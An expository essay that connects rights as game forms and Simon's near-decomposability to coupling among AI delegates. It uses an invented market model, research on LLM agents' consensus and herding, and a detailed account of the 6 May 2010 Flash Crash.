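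Redefining rights also doesn't remove the conflict in Sen's theorem, and Suzumura notes that those who define rights as game forms don't claim that it does. Two neighbours can each have complete control over their own walls and still end up with a pair of bedrooms that both like less than the reverse. In *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) derive conditions on the game form under which the conflict with the Pareto principle returns.

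Gaertner and his co-authors assume that society has already granted the rights, and they set aside how to decide which actions belong to whom. But suppose two people share an office and one smokes. Lighting a cigarette could be part of the smoker's private sphere, or clean air could be part of the other person's. It is hard to draw the boundary without comparing the outcomes. Nozick's view is the better account of whether anyone has violated a right to choose a shirt, but it offers little help in deciding which rights people should have.

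### What control over actions secures

Even with the boundaries settled, a list of permitted actions may not be enough to describe a right. Pattanaik and Xu consider a worker who may practise Hinduism or Islam, and an employer who learns her choice and then decides whether to fire her. The employer has four possible policies: fire her in either case, keep her in either case, fire her only if she is a Hindu, or fire her only if she is a Muslim. Religious freedom rules out the last two because they make the decision depend on her religion, but it doesn't forbid firing as such. So the law can give her a private sphere by preventing someone else's response from depending on her choice, though Pattanaik and Xu point out that the employer's motives are still the reason for the rule.

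Their other example is about a woman whose country has just given her the right to go out unescorted, and whose husband would illegally punish her for doing so. Staying at home is worth 100 to her, and going out and being punished is worth 10. In one version, going out without punishment would be worth 40, so she would stay at home anyway. In the other it would be worth 120, so only the threat keeps her at home. Pattanaik and Xu think that the husband actually violates her right only in the second version. The couple behave the same way in both versions, so an observer would need to know her preferences to tell them apart.

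Despite both difficulties, the feature view keeps its main advantage, which is that it makes everyone's rights compatible. Each person picks an action, every combination of actions leads to an outcome, and no outcome can contradict anyone's right to pick, so the shirt cycle never arises. This works for any number of people and any preferences, so it is always possible to define private spheres over actions.

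Whether the shirts match depends on both people's choices, so it is in neither person's sphere. By choosing his own shirt, the conformist can rule out both outcomes in which he wears white, or both in which he wears blue, but not both outcomes in which the colours differ. If he were decisive over both of his pairs in Gibbard's sense, he would have that power, which Gaertner and his co-authors regard as a reason to reject such rights. He could use it only by controlling what the non-conformist wears.

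A referee of the 1992 paper suggested that people might have a "right to conform" or a "right to be different." The authors replied that a right to be different means only that others may not punish someone for differing. Of a person who tries to be different and fails, they wrote: "His lack of foresight may be lamented, but not his lack of the right." This is a reasonable account of the right, but it concedes that the right doesn't guarantee that the person will differ. If the conformist cares only about matching, neither shirt is better for him on average, and his outcome depends entirely on the combination of shirts, which interdependence theory calls pure behaviour control. He would be certain to match if he could see the other shirt before dressing, and the non-conformist would be certain to differ if she dressed last, but the right to choose a shirt doesn't determine who dresses last.

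Pattanaik and Xu run into the same limit when they try to measure freedom. When others also affect the result, we can describe a person's freedom as a choice between sets of possible outcomes, one set for each action. An action then secures only what all the outcomes in its set have in common. For the conformist in white, this is the colour of his own shirt. They give the example of a badly paid worker who is free to join a strike, but may get a pay rise or lose his job depending on how many others join. He can secure his own absence from work, but the pay rise depends on the combination of everyone's choices.

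## How the speed and density of interaction weaken independence

A striker's pay depends heavily on how many of his coworkers strike with him, and only slightly on a strike at another firm. Most influences between people are slight, and ignoring them usually does no harm. The economist Herbert Simon worked out when it is safe to ignore slight influences, and for how long.

### A building with leaky walls

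In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

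Simon represents the building as a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every cubicle. Each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or small. Simon calls the upper limit on those outside entries epsilon and calls a system with such a matrix nearly decomposable. The number of real systems that qualify depends on how small epsilon must be.

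In this invented example, a building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles in each. An entry of 0.25 means that in an hour one cubicle's temperature moves a quarter of the way towards the other's.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.25 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 0.25 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | – |

Epsilon is 0.01 here, and the temperatures develop like this:

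| | Start | After 5 hours | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 19.8 | 15.4 |
| A2 | 10 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| B1 | 16 | 10.7 | 14.6 |
| B2 | 4 | 10.3 | 14.6 |

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already proved the general result. In the short run, each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the other parts. In the long run, each part depends on the others only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. After five hours, room A's average is 95 per cent its own starting average and 5 per cent room B's. After five days, the proportions are 54 and 46 per cent. Only B's average affects A's average, so A's average would have been the same at every moment if both cubicles in B had started at 10 degrees. One thermometer per room is therefore enough once the temperatures within each room have evened out.

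If heat moved a hundred times faster everywhere in this building, the rooms would reach their five-day readings in 72 minutes. The matrix would still be nearly decomposable, since the walls would insulate as well as before relative to the partitions. But someone who checked the thermometers once a day would never see a room with its own temperature. Greater density, in the form of extra openings between the rooms, raises epsilon. With entries of 0.1 between the rooms, only 66 per cent of A's average would be its own after five hours.

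In *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) state the theorem in terms of a time T, which exists for any error the analyst chooses to accept, provided the flows between groups are weak enough. Before T, the analyst can treat the groups as unconnected, and after it, one number per group describes the whole system. This works only if things mix inside each group faster than they escape from it. The condition has to hold for all the groups together, and Yu and colleagues see little reason why a large, varied network would develop such uniformity by itself.

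One proposal is to test one group at a time. On a standard test model of a power grid, made of three linked copies of a smaller grid, replacing one copy with a single value hardly changed how the rest behaved. Replacing an arbitrary part of the grid instead gave badly wrong results. The simplification therefore depends on drawing the boundaries in the right places. It also depends on epsilon, and *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) derives how the error varies with the strongest coupling between groups.

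### One conversation at a time

Simon thought that societies were nearly decomposable too. People in an organisation deal mostly with a few superiors, subordinates and associates, so the boundaries between departments work like the walls between rooms. The price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and on aggregates such as the general price level. His one exception was consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy.

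Simon begins his explanation of this structure with chemistry. Two oxygen atoms that join use up their capacity to form strong bonds, so the molecule interacts only weakly with its neighbours and oxygen stays a gas. Carbon atoms can link into a chain and still form bonds at its ends, so the chain can grow indefinitely. Strong bonds produce small separate groups only if the capacity for them runs out. For people, the limited capacity is attention. A person, he wrote, "can carry on only one conversation at a time." A speech can reach any number of listeners, but most other contact takes time from both sides, which limits how many friends a person can have.

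There is good evidence for such a limit. Miritello, Lara and colleagues (2013), in *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction*, analysed 19 months of calls between about 20 million mobile phone users. Over seven months people gained about eight contacts on average and lost about as many, so the number they kept active hardly changed. Calls between the same pair were 14 days apart on average. Online tools don't seem to have removed the limit. According to *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, social media have had little effect on the size of people's networks, partly because close relationships take time and memory is limited.

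A limit on attention doesn't guarantee tidy groups, though. The philosopher Daniel Little argues in *Complex systems* that Simon expected near-decomposability because he had in mind things that someone designed or that evolved out of stable smaller parts. Much of a city arose in neither way. House prices, crime and school truancy come out of separate processes that affect one another, and a trade union belongs to both the political system and the workplace without being contained in either. Little's argument seems right. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, also finds that the matrices of real systems often lack Simon's neat blocks, and handles them by sorting the links by strength and analysing each level separately. Even so, people's limited attention keeps most of their links weak, whatever the pattern.

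AI delegates can hold many more conversations at once than people can. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, published in March 2026, an AI interviewer spoke with 80,508 people in one week. If each interview took 15 minutes, an average of about 120 were in progress at once. A human interviewer doing four an hour, 40 hours a week, would have needed about ten years.

Holding many conversations doesn't by itself connect the people in them. An interviewer can talk to 80,000 people without any of them affecting another. The outcomes become coupled when something passes from one conversation to the next, such as a price, a rumour or the last free appointment. This happens constantly when delegates buy, sell and book for people. A delegate might compare 5,000 sellers every minute, while its owner may never have dealt with more than ten. The delegate responds to each of those sellers, and other delegates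 respond to its bid.

### How much of an outcome is one's own

A simple invented model shows how far this could go. Cora has a stall in a market with 1,000 other stalls. Busy stalls attract crowds that also stop at other stalls, so each stall benefits when the others do well. Each stall's takings equal its own pull (what the owner's work brings in) plus *b*, the coupling, times the average takings of the others.

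Suppose *b* is 0.9. After one round, Cora's takings are one part from her own pull and 0.9 parts from everyone else's, so her own share is 1/1.9, or 53 per cent. The other stalls' takings also depend on one another, so a second round adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 parts, and after *k* rounds the total is 1 + b + b² + … + b^k. Cora's own part is still 1, because in such a large market almost nothing she adds comes back to her through the others, so her own share is (1 − b)/(1 − b^(k+1)).

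| Coupling *b* | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 21% | 11% | 10% |

Speed raises *k*, the number of rounds between one human decision and the next. Suppose Cora rethinks her stall every evening. If the stalls affect each other once a day, her share is 53 per cent when she next decides. If delegates run the stalls and respond to one another every ten minutes, it falls to about 11 per cent in little more than three hours. Faster responses do little harm when the coupling is weak, since at 0.1 Cora keeps at least 90 per cent however many rounds there are. Speed doesn't change the final share either. Stallholders without delegates would reach the same 10 per cent if they left everything alone for a month, but delegates reach it before anyone has had a chance to reconsider.

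Density can raise *b*. Suppose each stall that affects Cora's takings adds 0.01 to *b*, so that ten stalls make it 0.1 and ninety make it 0.9. If Cora kept up these links in person, a new one would probably weaken or replace an old one, as in the phone records, and *b* would stay roughly the same. But a delegate can follow the ninetieth stall as closely as the first, so *b* can keep rising. At a hundred stalls it reaches 1, and the influence of the others grows without limit from round to round.

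A low own share isn't necessarily bad for Cora. Her pull adds as much to her takings at a *b* of 0.9 as at 0.1, and her share falls only because the others add more. If every stall has a pull of 10, each ends up taking 100 at 0.9, compared with about 11 at 0.1. Many people would accept a lower own share in return for higher takings. But 90 of Cora's 100 comes from other people, and she can lose it because of them.

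### When other people's effects cancel out

The own share does not measure how often that happens, because it compares influences as if everybody changed by the same amount at once. In an ordinary week, some stallholders have good days while others have bad ones, so the effects largely cancel.

Suppose that every stall's pull varies equally from day to day, that *b* is 0.9, and that all rounds are complete. Suppose also that Cora's good and bad days are unrelated to anyone else's, though the other stalls' may be correlated with one another. The table gives the percentage of the variation in Cora's takings that comes from her own pull.

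| Other stalls | No correlation | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 29% | 19% |
| 100 | 59% | 42% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 53% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 55% | 11% |

If the other 1,000 act independently, Cora's own actions account for about 93 per cent of the variation in her takings, even though she has only 10 per cent of the influence over them. This is a strong reason to worry less about dense interaction. It also explains why people in large cities who depend on strangers for nearly everything can still feel that their days are their own.

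Correlation removes the benefit. A correlation of 0.1 means that about a tenth of the variation in each stall's pull comes from something the stalls share, such as the weather. That shared tenth doesn't cancel, however many stalls there are. The others' average pull enters Cora's takings with a weight of about 9 (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on). Variance grows with the square of the weight, so the shared part contributes about 81 × 0.1, or 8, units of variance for every 1 from Cora. She then accounts for about 11 per cent of the variance in her own takings. With a correlation of 0.01, which a stallholder would have trouble noticing, she accounts for about half.

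The coupling must also be strong. At a *b* of 0.1, Cora would keep about 99 per cent of the variation even if all the other stalls moved in perfect step.

### Delegates built on the same model

Delegates' actions can be correlated even if every delegate obeys its principal perfectly. No principal spells out everything, so a delegate has to decide for itself which supplier to try first or how to react to a rumour. Delegates that run on the same underlying AI model are likely to fill such gaps in the same way, and the arithmetic above suggests that a small common element is enough to matter. Different instructions from different principals reduce the correlation, but how much depends on how different people's wishes are. On Friday evening, for example, a lot of people want the same table at the same restaurant.

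Agents may also become alike by watching each other. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had groups of identical agents choose between two options, with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time saw what all the others currently favoured and chose again. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached unanimous agreement in all 20 runs, while those on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

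They summarise the behaviour with a number they call the majority force. When it is 1, an agent that sees a 60–40 split picks the majority option about 60 per cent of the time, which reproduces the split. When it is 3.75, the value that matches how quickly GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed, the agent picks the majority option about 82 per cent of the time, and a small lead grows until everyone agrees. For small majorities, the majority force has the same role as *b* in the market, and differences grow when it is above 1.

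For most models, the tendency to follow the majority weakens as the group gets larger. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes practically unattainable beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They compare these sizes with a limit of about 200 for informal human groups, drawn from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's work. An agent instructed to buy a particular product has a reason to resist the majority, but the agents in this study had no principals and nothing at stake, which probably made it easier to follow.

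Agreement is also easy to reach by imitation. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports on a harder game, in which a group must reach a target together and players receive feedback only about the whole group. Larger groups did worse, and the decline was often steeper for AI agents than for people. Some human players kept the same guess for an entire game, and more did so in larger groups, which left fewer players to coordinate. No AI agent did this, and the agents kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the target. If everyone corrects the same error at once, the group overshoots, as the two workshops on the lake did.

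### Predicting an average and controlling it

Simon's aggregates can make a person's future easier to forecast without giving her more control over it. Suppose each stall's pull averages 10 and typically varies by 1 from day to day. If the other stalls act independently, they contribute about 90 to Cora's takings, and that total typically varies by only 0.3. She can plan around it with confidence, but she can't change it. One more unit of pull from her adds about one unit to her takings, while one more from each of the others adds nine. If the others halved their pull, she would have to raise hers from 10 to 55 to make up the loss.

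With a correlation of 0.1, the typical variation in the others' contribution is about 2.9, nearly three times that of Cora's own pull. This makes the average harder to predict, but it needn't be unpredictable. If the stalls are correlated because of rain, Cora can use Monday's weather forecast to predict Tuesday's average. Similarly, drivers' decisions at rush hour are highly correlated, yet the resulting jam is among the most predictable events of the day. Good forecasts let people prepare for an average that no individual can change.

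Some parties can influence what a whole group of agents does. In an experiment called the naming game, AI agents have to settle on a shared word for an object. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes work in which minorities influenced the word the whole group adopted. A company whose model runs half of the stalls has even more influence. If an update makes all 500 delegates a little more energetic, raising the pull of each by 1, Cora's takings go up by about 4.5, and if it makes them more cautious, her takings go down by as much. The delegates don't have to disobey anyone, because the update changes only what they do in situations their instructions don't cover. Correlation can therefore move control from many people to the few who supply what the delegates have in common.

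### Random networks and May's condition

A market with *b* below 1 at least settles down. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked when a large system with random connections would settle down. In the ecosystem he considered, each species would return to its normal number by itself after a disturbance, but a proportion *C* of all possible pairs of species also affect each other, with random signs and a typical strength σ. According to Allesina, a system of *S* species almost surely recovers from small disturbances if σ√(SC) is less than 1, and almost surely doesn't if it is more.

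The product SC is the number of links each species has. With a typical strength of 0.1, the limit is 100 links. Random effects partly cancel, so their combined force grows only with the square root of their number. If the number of links goes up a hundredfold, the strength of each has to fall to a tenth to stay within the limit. In the market, all the effects have the same sign, so links of strength 0.1 would reach the limit at only 10.

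May also noticed that dividing species into groups can make a system more stable. For one set of random systems with 12 species, the chance of stability was practically zero. When the same number of links ran only within three separate groups of four species, the chance rose to 35 per cent. This agrees with Simon, since the groups are like rooms in his building with perfect walls between them.

Large ecosystems do exist, and Allesina calls May's result difficult to reconcile with the diversity in nature. The debate continues. May's argument assumes that the species are in equilibrium and that their interactions are complex enough to model as random (Akjouj et al., 2024, *Complex systems in ecology*). Networks of species aren't random, and neither are networks of customers and suppliers, so we can't use May's formula to decide how many contacts an AI delegate should have.

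However, the objection is weaker for new networks than for old ones. An ecosystem that has lasted for ten thousand years has already lost the arrangements that didn't work. Simon made a similar argument with two watchmakers who were often interrupted by the telephone. One built his watches from stable sub-assemblies, while the other's unfinished watches fell apart at every call. Systems survive when their parts hold together. A network of AI agents connected last month hasn't yet been through this kind of selection, so a random network may be a better model of it than of a forest.

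### Delegates that lower the coupling

In the market model, every stall affects every other equally, whereas real influence is concentrated among neighbours, so a small group can be tightly coupled even if the whole market isn't. The model also keeps the owners' pull fixed from round to round. The values of *b* are invented, so the figures can show how the own share varies with coupling and speed, but not how large it is in any real setting. Finally, the effects add up, which makes Cora's choice separable. The model doesn't cover the harder case in which effects multiply, as they did for the lake workshops that had to purify their water.

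It also treats *b* as outside Cora's control, though a delegate could help her lower it. She could tell her delegate to ignore small changes in the other stalls' takings, just as some human players kept the same guess. The delegate might also find regular customers who come whatever the crowd does, or sign contracts months ahead so that a bad week elsewhere doesn't reach her. Such contracts take time to arrange, and a person who can hold only one conversation at a time may never get round to them. If these measures cut *b* from 0.9 to 0.5, Cora's own share in the end would rise from 10 to 50 per cent. The market could also reduce *k*, for example by letting delegates respond to each other only at fixed times, as some proposals for stock exchanges would by matching orders in batches.

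Whether people would want this depends on how the influences they shut out affect them. At the shared well, Ben's pumping only reduces Ada's water, so a tank of her own would give her more control and more to drink. But the crowds in Cora's market are mostly good for her. If all the stalls cut the coupling to 0.5, her share of the influence on her takings would rise from a tenth to a half, but her takings would fall from 100 to 20.

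## Automated trading and the market crash of 6 May 2010

Cora could loosen her ties to the other stalls and keep selling, but traders in a financial market cannot do this as easily, because everyone who buys or sells the same contract faces the same price. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then regained most of that loss almost as quickly. Programs did much of the trading in this "Flash Crash", and as far as anyone has shown, they traded as their owners had told them to.

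### The sale, the fall and the recovery

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth about $55,000.

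At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. The regulators don't name the company, but an unnamed source told the Associated Press that it was Waddell & Reed, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). The company's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

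High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell constantly and hold little, were among the first buyers, and they built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell about 3 per cent. As other buyers became scarce, they traded contracts back and forth with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

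By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

A separate crisis in individual shares continued after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that paused when prices moved too sharply. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

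### A selling rule that fed on other people's trading

The fund company set its program to sell at 9 per cent of trading volume, but it did not control that volume. Over the previous three days the market had traded about 99 contracts a second. At that volume, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company combined manual trading with programs that also used price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

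Part of the difference was that the market was already busy that day. But the program's own sales also added to the volume it was measuring, and so did every later trade in the same contracts. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *m* more times within the minute. Each minute's volume is then the trading that would have happened anyway plus 0.09 × (1 + *m*) times the previous minute's volume. If the other trading stays at its usual level, the volume settles as follows:

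| Resales per contract sold | Volume compared with other trading alone | Time to sell 75,000 at that volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 5 | 2.2 times | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 8 | 5.3 times | 27 minutes |
| 11 | grows without limit | – |

Nobody knows what *m* was on 6 May, and it surely changed from minute to minute. The table shows why it mattered that the fast traders spent 14 seconds trading contracts among themselves. Under the 9 per cent rule, trading of 27,000 contracts called for the sale of up to 2,400 more, though the fast traders had bought only about 200, net, from other traders. The rule treated high volume as a sign that there were many buyers, which it usually is.

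### What each owner had asked for

None of the main groups of programs had an instruction about where the price should end up:

| Program or order | Its rule | What it responded to | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund company's | Sell 9 per cent of recent volume | Everyone's trading | Pushed the price down |
| Fast traders' | Trade constantly, hold little | Their own holdings, prices | Added volume, and sales during the fall |
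| Arbitrageurs' | Buy where it is cheap, sell where it is dear | Gaps between markets | Carried the fall to shares |
| Share dealers' | Pause when prices jump | Sudden price moves | Removed buyers |
| Small investors' stop-loss orders | Sell if the price falls to a set level | A falling price | Added sales |

The stop-loss customers came closest to giving an instruction about price, and they did badly. Someone who owns a $35 share and places a stop-loss at $30 wants to lose no more than about $5. The order sells the share once the price touches $30, but at whatever price buyers are then offering, which on 6 May could be a penny. The customer controlled when the share was sold, but the price depended on everyone else, much as Ada controlled her pump but not the level of the well.

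The programs depended on one another through this common price, since every sale lowered what all other holders could get. Similar positions made the fall worse. By 2:41 the fast traders as a group held more contracts than they wanted, so they sold at the same time and their trades didn't offset one another. The programs also reacted to the effects of one another's trades. A sale raised the volume, which triggered another sale, and a lower price set off stop-losses or made a dealer's program pause. In terms of the market-stall model, the programs were strongly coupled, and they reacted to one another many times in a few minutes.

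Prices always depend on many people, and a market would be useless if they didn't. On 6 May, each trader's best action came to depend more on what the others did. A plan to sell 9 per cent of trading volume is reasonable if the others keep buying, but bad if most of them are trying to sell too.

### Evidence from individual accounts

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied the role of fast traders using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account on each side. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 did about a third of all trading on the earlier days and 29 per cent on 6 May. They used the label "market makers" for slower accounts that also bought and sold all day without building up large positions.

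Over the four days, the 16 fast accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Even if all of them had bought up to those levels and refused to sell, they could have absorbed only a small part of the 75,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, probably because they could offset their purchases by selling shares.

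Kirilenko and colleagues then tested, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. They found that this relationship changed for the market makers during the price fall, but found no significant change for the fast traders until after the trading pause. Some of the market makers didn't trade at all that day.

This is good evidence that the fast traders didn't panic or suddenly switch strategy, although the fall lasted less than 14 minutes, and a test on so little data could miss a modest change. It is weaker evidence that they were harmless, because a trading rule that does no damage on an ordinary day can do a lot when a very large seller is using volume as a guide. On the earlier days, the same 16 accounts made about 58 per cent of the purchases that used up the last offers before a price rise, compared with about 34 per cent of all purchases. They got to the remaining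 orders first, so slower traders had to deal at the next price.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately. In the published version, they drop the statement about causes and say only that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change. The data can support only this narrower claim. In his conference slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle (2014) argues that the fast traders' holdings were too small to cause or prevent the crash, though their volume sped up selling under the 9 per cent rule. On that view, the fast traders' combined volume mattered even though no single trader's action mattered much.

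### Other explanations

If the regulators' account is right, the fund company's choice of program mattered most. A price limit would have stopped the sale part way down. But the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the pause came, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was rising. The same instruction was in effect during both the quarter-hour crash and the recovery in the next few minutes, so the sale can't be the whole explanation. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

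Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, think the trouble was that markets became disconnected. Normally arbitrageurs buy from a large seller in one market and quickly resell in others, so the seller in effect reaches buyers everywhere. If arbitrageurs stop, the seller reaches only local buyers and has to accept a much lower price (Menkveld, 2017). According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices diverged across trading venues just before the crash, and the stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

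Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, which seems fair, since a shortage of buyers could have caused both the breakdown in arbitrage and the crash. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the regulators' finding that arbitrageurs carried the selling from the E-mini into shares, unless the arbitrageurs did that first and withdrew later. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, though, the people who mattered were those who stopped trading. Links between markets would then have helped by spreading the cost of absorbing a fall, even though they also spread the fall to people who had nothing to do with it.

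In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that he was accused of placing large sell orders he never meant to fill, to make others think the price was about to fall, and that the CFTC, a US regulator, claimed this "directly contributed" to the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but the plea did not settle how much his orders moved the price. By the CFTC's own account he had switched off his main program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he used similar methods on many other days without a crash. He may have helped make the market fragile, but it's hard to see him as the main cause.

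### Trading halts

The five-second pause stopped the programs from reacting to one another's latest trades. Traders could still submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none, so there was no new price to trigger another sale and no volume for the 9 per cent rule to count. The exchange then reopened with an auction, which matched the collected orders at one price.

Prices steadied immediately after the pause, so it may have helped, but this is a single case, and buyers might have come back anyway at such a low price. The pause also covered only one market. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The rule first applied to companies in the S&P 500 and, by September, covered about 1,000 large companies and some funds.

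On 24 August 2015, US markets opened in turmoil despite these rules. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 19 per cent of all exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share, fell by 20 per cent or more. There were well over a thousand trading halts that day. Some probably helped, but halts can also do harm. Arbitrageurs keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares inside it, and they can't do that confidently if some of those shares have no current price. Halting a falling share can therefore let the fund fall too far.

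Halts can create dependence if traders see them coming. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on the rule's first day and again three days later, and the regulator then suspended the rule. This probably happened partly because holders who expect the market to close want to sell before it does. When the market is down 4 per cent, the decision to sell then depends on whether others will sell, even for a holder with no other reason to. The five-second pause of 2010 was too short and too sudden to cause much of a rush to sell.

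### Auctions every tenth of a second

Halts interrupt continuous trading, in which exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, only occasionally. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. Exchanges would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

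Suppose a dealer in New York offers shares in an S&P 500 fund at $100.00. The E-mini jumps in Chicago, so the shares are now worth $100.10. The dealer and nine rival firms see this at the same moment. The dealer sends a message to cancel the old offer, and each rival sends an order to buy it. The exchange handles messages in order of arrival and all ten firms are equally fast, so the dealer's cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Otherwise a rival buys at $100.00 and makes 10 cents a share. To cover such losses, dealers charge ordinary investors a bit more on every trade.

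With an auction every tenth of a second, the dealer nearly always has time to cancel its old offer. If the offer does stay in, the nine rivals have to bid against each other for it, which pushes the price up to almost $100.10 and leaves the winner almost nothing. In a continuous market, a firm that is a thousandth of a second faster than the dealer wins every race. With auctions, it gains from its speed only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of a second, or 1 per cent of the interval, in which it can still react and the dealer can't.

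Auctions also stop firms from spending money to outrun each other. Suppose two firms compete for gains worth 10 in total, the faster one takes everything, and a faster cable costs 3. If neither buys a cable, they share the gains and get 5 each. If both buy one, they still share the gains but get only 2 each. A firm that buys alone gets 7 and leaves the other with nothing, so each firm buys a cable regardless of what the other does. If auctions cut the value of being faster to 1 per cent of 10, or 0.1, neither buys, and a firm's result no longer depends on its rival's cable. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a private cable between Chicago and New York built in 2010 for $300 million.

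Budish and colleagues support their argument with data from exchanges. The E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund move almost perfectly together when measured over a minute, but their movements are almost unrelated when measured over a thousandth of a second, so brief price gaps constantly open for traders to exploit. Between 2005 and 2011 the typical gap shrank from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, while the profit per gap hardly changed. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a slide presentation in favour of batch auctions, takes this as evidence that competition in the arms race does not eliminate the profits. In 2022 Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange to show that races made up about a fifth of trading volume in the largest shares. They estimated that a design without races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent, but their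 data came from continuous markets, not from an exchange that had switched designs.

Romero notes that defenders of fast trading say it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. It is also risky for an exchange to be the first to stop offering immediate trades, because traders who value them might prefer an exchange that still does.

I doubt batch auctions would have prevented the Flash Crash, though. A program can still sell 9 per cent of volume in auctions, and 600 auctions a minute would give programs plenty of chances to react to one another. Auctions make a trader's result independent of other traders' speed, but they don't add buyers when a seller needs far more than there are.

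### Language models as traders

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent built on a language model can read the news and act on an instruction such as "invest cautiously". In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) put such agents into a simulated stock market and gave them different strategies, such as looking for undervalued shares, following trends or acting as a dealer. The agents kept to their strategies, but the market still produced bubbles. He also warns that similar prompts can lead to correlated behaviour. As in 2010, traders that followed their instructions together produced prices that none of them had chosen, though a simulation can't show how often this would happen with real money.

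Language models may be less prone than people to herding, which is one kind of correlation. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated classic herding experiments with AI agents. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The AI agents relied mostly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people had. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, they could be led to herd in situations where herding is profitable.

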